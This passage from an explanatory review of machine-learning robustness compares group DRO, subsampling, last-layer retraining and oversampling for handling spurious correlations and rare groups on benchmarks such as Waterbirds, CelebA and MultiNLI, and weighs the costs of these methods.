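A simpler way to balance the groups is to cut them all down to the size of the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares this method with group DRO and with drawing training examples from all groups equally often. Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with cut-down groups, 78.4% with equal sampling, 80.5% with group DRO and 73.5% with ordinary training.

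Dropping examples depends far less on early stopping and weight decay than equal sampling or group DRO does. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with dropping, 12 with equal sampling and 10.3 with group DRO. This agrees with the cat and dog experiment. In a linear model, the maximum-margin boundary depends on the examples closest to it, so removing some of them moves the boundary, but repeating them does not.

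Larger networks can memorise small groups more easily, which may make reweighting less useful. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that when minority groups were given more weight, larger networks did worse on the worst group than smaller ones. But in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), larger pretrained networks did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and networks trained from scratch did not get worse with size.

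### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues train the network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one fitted to a small set of held-out examples in which all groups are equally common. This is quick because the new layer is a linear classifier. To use more of the held-out data, they fit the layer ten times on different balanced selections and average the results.

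The table shows worst-group accuracy for these methods. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are a spurious feature because they are most common in contradictions.

| Study | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
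| | Equal sampling | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| | Equal sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| | Dropping | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| | Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| | New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

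Results for ordinary training differ by more than 20 points between studies, so comparisons between methods are only safe within one study. Group DRO gains 27.7 points on Waterbirds in the first study and 1.6 in the second. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method, including ordinary training, and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Such tuning may account for a good part of the gains that other papers credit to special training methods.

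Group DRO succeeds most clearly on MultiNLI. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the spurious feature doesn't help a model classify most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing the groups is too strong here, because it discards most of the examples to remove a mild correlation.

All three studies used image networks and versions of BERT that are small by today's standards. None of them tested logit adjustment.

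### Was the feature already there?

A new last layer can only combine what the earlier layers compute, so its success means that those layers already represented the useful feature and the old last layer gave it too little weight.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether special training methods improve the layers before the last one. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. With a new last layer, the two networks scored 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no special method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layer was replaced, and replacing it did not improve the best group DRO networks on most of the datasets. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by finding a better last layer.

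However, Waterbirds is weak evidence that the network learned these features from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a new last layer, and it scored 88.2%. A larger pretrained network scored 94.0% this way and 94.3% when they also trained its earlier layers on Waterbirds, so pretraining had already supplied almost everything the task needs. On the other datasets, training the earlier layers helped every network they tested.

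The two-part images with a digit on top are a better test because the networks started from random weights. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training images, Kirichenko and colleagues could still decode the bottom half from the networks with high accuracy in all three datasets, even when it showed a car or a truck. So a small share of exceptions was enough for the networks to represent the feature. But a feature that itself occurs in only ten images might still be missing from the earlier layers, in which case a new last layer could not add it.

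### Features lost in pretraining

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that such losses are common when developers pretrain on mixed data. They start with a mixture of four small datasets of points in a plane, with class A at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and class B at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the least common point. If that point is (−1, 0), the classifier needs only the first coordinate, and a network that keeps no more features than it needs will drop the second.

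One of the four datasets has half of its points at (0, 1) and a quarter at each of the A points. The second coordinate alone classifies it perfectly. A new last layer that receives only the first coordinate can classify at most 75% of the points correctly, even though the dataset was part of the pretraining mixture. The proportions of the mixture determine which coordinate pretraining keeps. Reweighting before pretraining could therefore preserve a feature that no later change to the last layer would recover.

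The example assumes that training discards redundant features and that the final classifier is linear. For evidence from real networks, the paper mostly reinterprets earlier results. On the two-part images with 1% exceptions, networks with a new last layer scored 94% when the bottom half showed clothes and 81% when it showed a car or truck. Networks trained directly on balanced data scored 97% and 90%. Kirichenko and colleagues described such results as close to the optimum, but the nine-point gap on images with a car or truck seems too large for that description.

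The paper's best evidence comes from combining networks. The researchers trained four networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, joined their outputs, and fitted a new last layer to classify photographs of plant and animal species. The combined network scored 46.6%, while a single network of the same total size scored 37.3%. On ImageNet itself, the two were almost equal, at 78.2% and 77.6%. Each of the four networks had apparently learned different features that worked equally well for ImageNet, much as in the lottery that Jiang and colleagues describe. The experiment did not vary how often any feature occurred, so it does not show that the features a single network missed were rare.

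### Triangular fours and pale cats

In the benchmarks above, researchers knew the groups in advance. In *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019) looked for rare features that nobody had labelled. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, they counted how many training images of a class activated it. An image's commonality score is the sum of the counts for the neurons it activates, divided by the sum for all neurons in the layer. An image gets a low score if it activates neurons that few others in its class do.

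The researchers gave nine small groups of volunteers the 25 test images of the digit 4 with the lowest scores and the 25 with the highest. Eight groups noticed that the low-scoring fours often had a closed, triangular top. Of the 5,842 fours in the training set, 377 were triangular. The researchers then added 1,000 triangular fours by oversampling, which raised their share from 6% to 20%, and trained a new network. The number of triangular fours among the 25 lowest-scoring test images fell from eight to four, and one appeared among the 25 highest.

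Adding samples had less effect on sevens with a horizontal bar, which originally made up 13% of the sevens. Adding 1,000 had no visible effect. Adding 4,000 brought them to nearly half of all sevens, and fewer of them then appeared among the lowest-scoring images.

Triangular fours activated more typical neurons after oversampling, but the paper gives no accuracy for them, so these figures don't show that the network classified them better. The paper does report accuracy for a second task, telling cats from dogs, where the rare feature was pale fur. Paterson and colleagues added 705 new photographs of pale cats instead of copies, and test accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.3%. Errors on dogs fell from 302 to 262, but errors on cats fell only from 224 to 222. Among the cats with unusually low scores, the new network corrected nine errors and made two new ones, so it must have made a net five more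 errors on the other cats. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the comparison used only one network before and one after.

### The costs

Average accuracy usually falls. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.0% with ordinary training, 95.1% with equal sampling and 93.5% with group DRO. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, training a new last layer lowered the average from 98.1% to 94.2%. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the background usually predicts the type of bird, so a network that stops relying on the background loses some average accuracy.

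Balancing also makes it easier to overfit a few examples. With equal sampling, one pass over Waterbirds includes each of the 56 pictures in the smallest group about 21 times, and each picture in the largest group about once every three passes. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison on MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ordinary training, both on average and on the worst group. They think it overemphasized the rare group.

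Language-model developers face the same choice when they set the mix of training texts. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that upweighting rare text can make a fact frequent enough for a model to learn, though this reduces the share of other text. But Lee and colleagues found that exact repeats soon stopped helping, so repeating a few documents has limited benefit.

Reweighting and oversampling also make label errors more influential, especially if the developer looks for rare examples automatically. One method in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly and then repeats every example it got wrong. Suppose the first network misclassifies all ten left-facing cows. Suppose also that 1% of the 20,000 pictures have wrong labels, and that the network's predictions disagree with those labels. The repeated set then contains ten useful pictures and 200 errors.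 The lowest-scoring sevens in Paterson and colleagues' study had a similar problem. Two groups of volunteers remarked that some of them were not sevens or had the wrong label.

People can instead label which group each example belongs to, and these labels matter most in the held-out data used to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, without group labels in the held-out data, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group labels in the training data mattered much less. Sampling the classes equally, which needs no group labels during training, reached an average worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, about two points below sampling the groups equally. Developers can't label a feature in either set if they don't know it exists.
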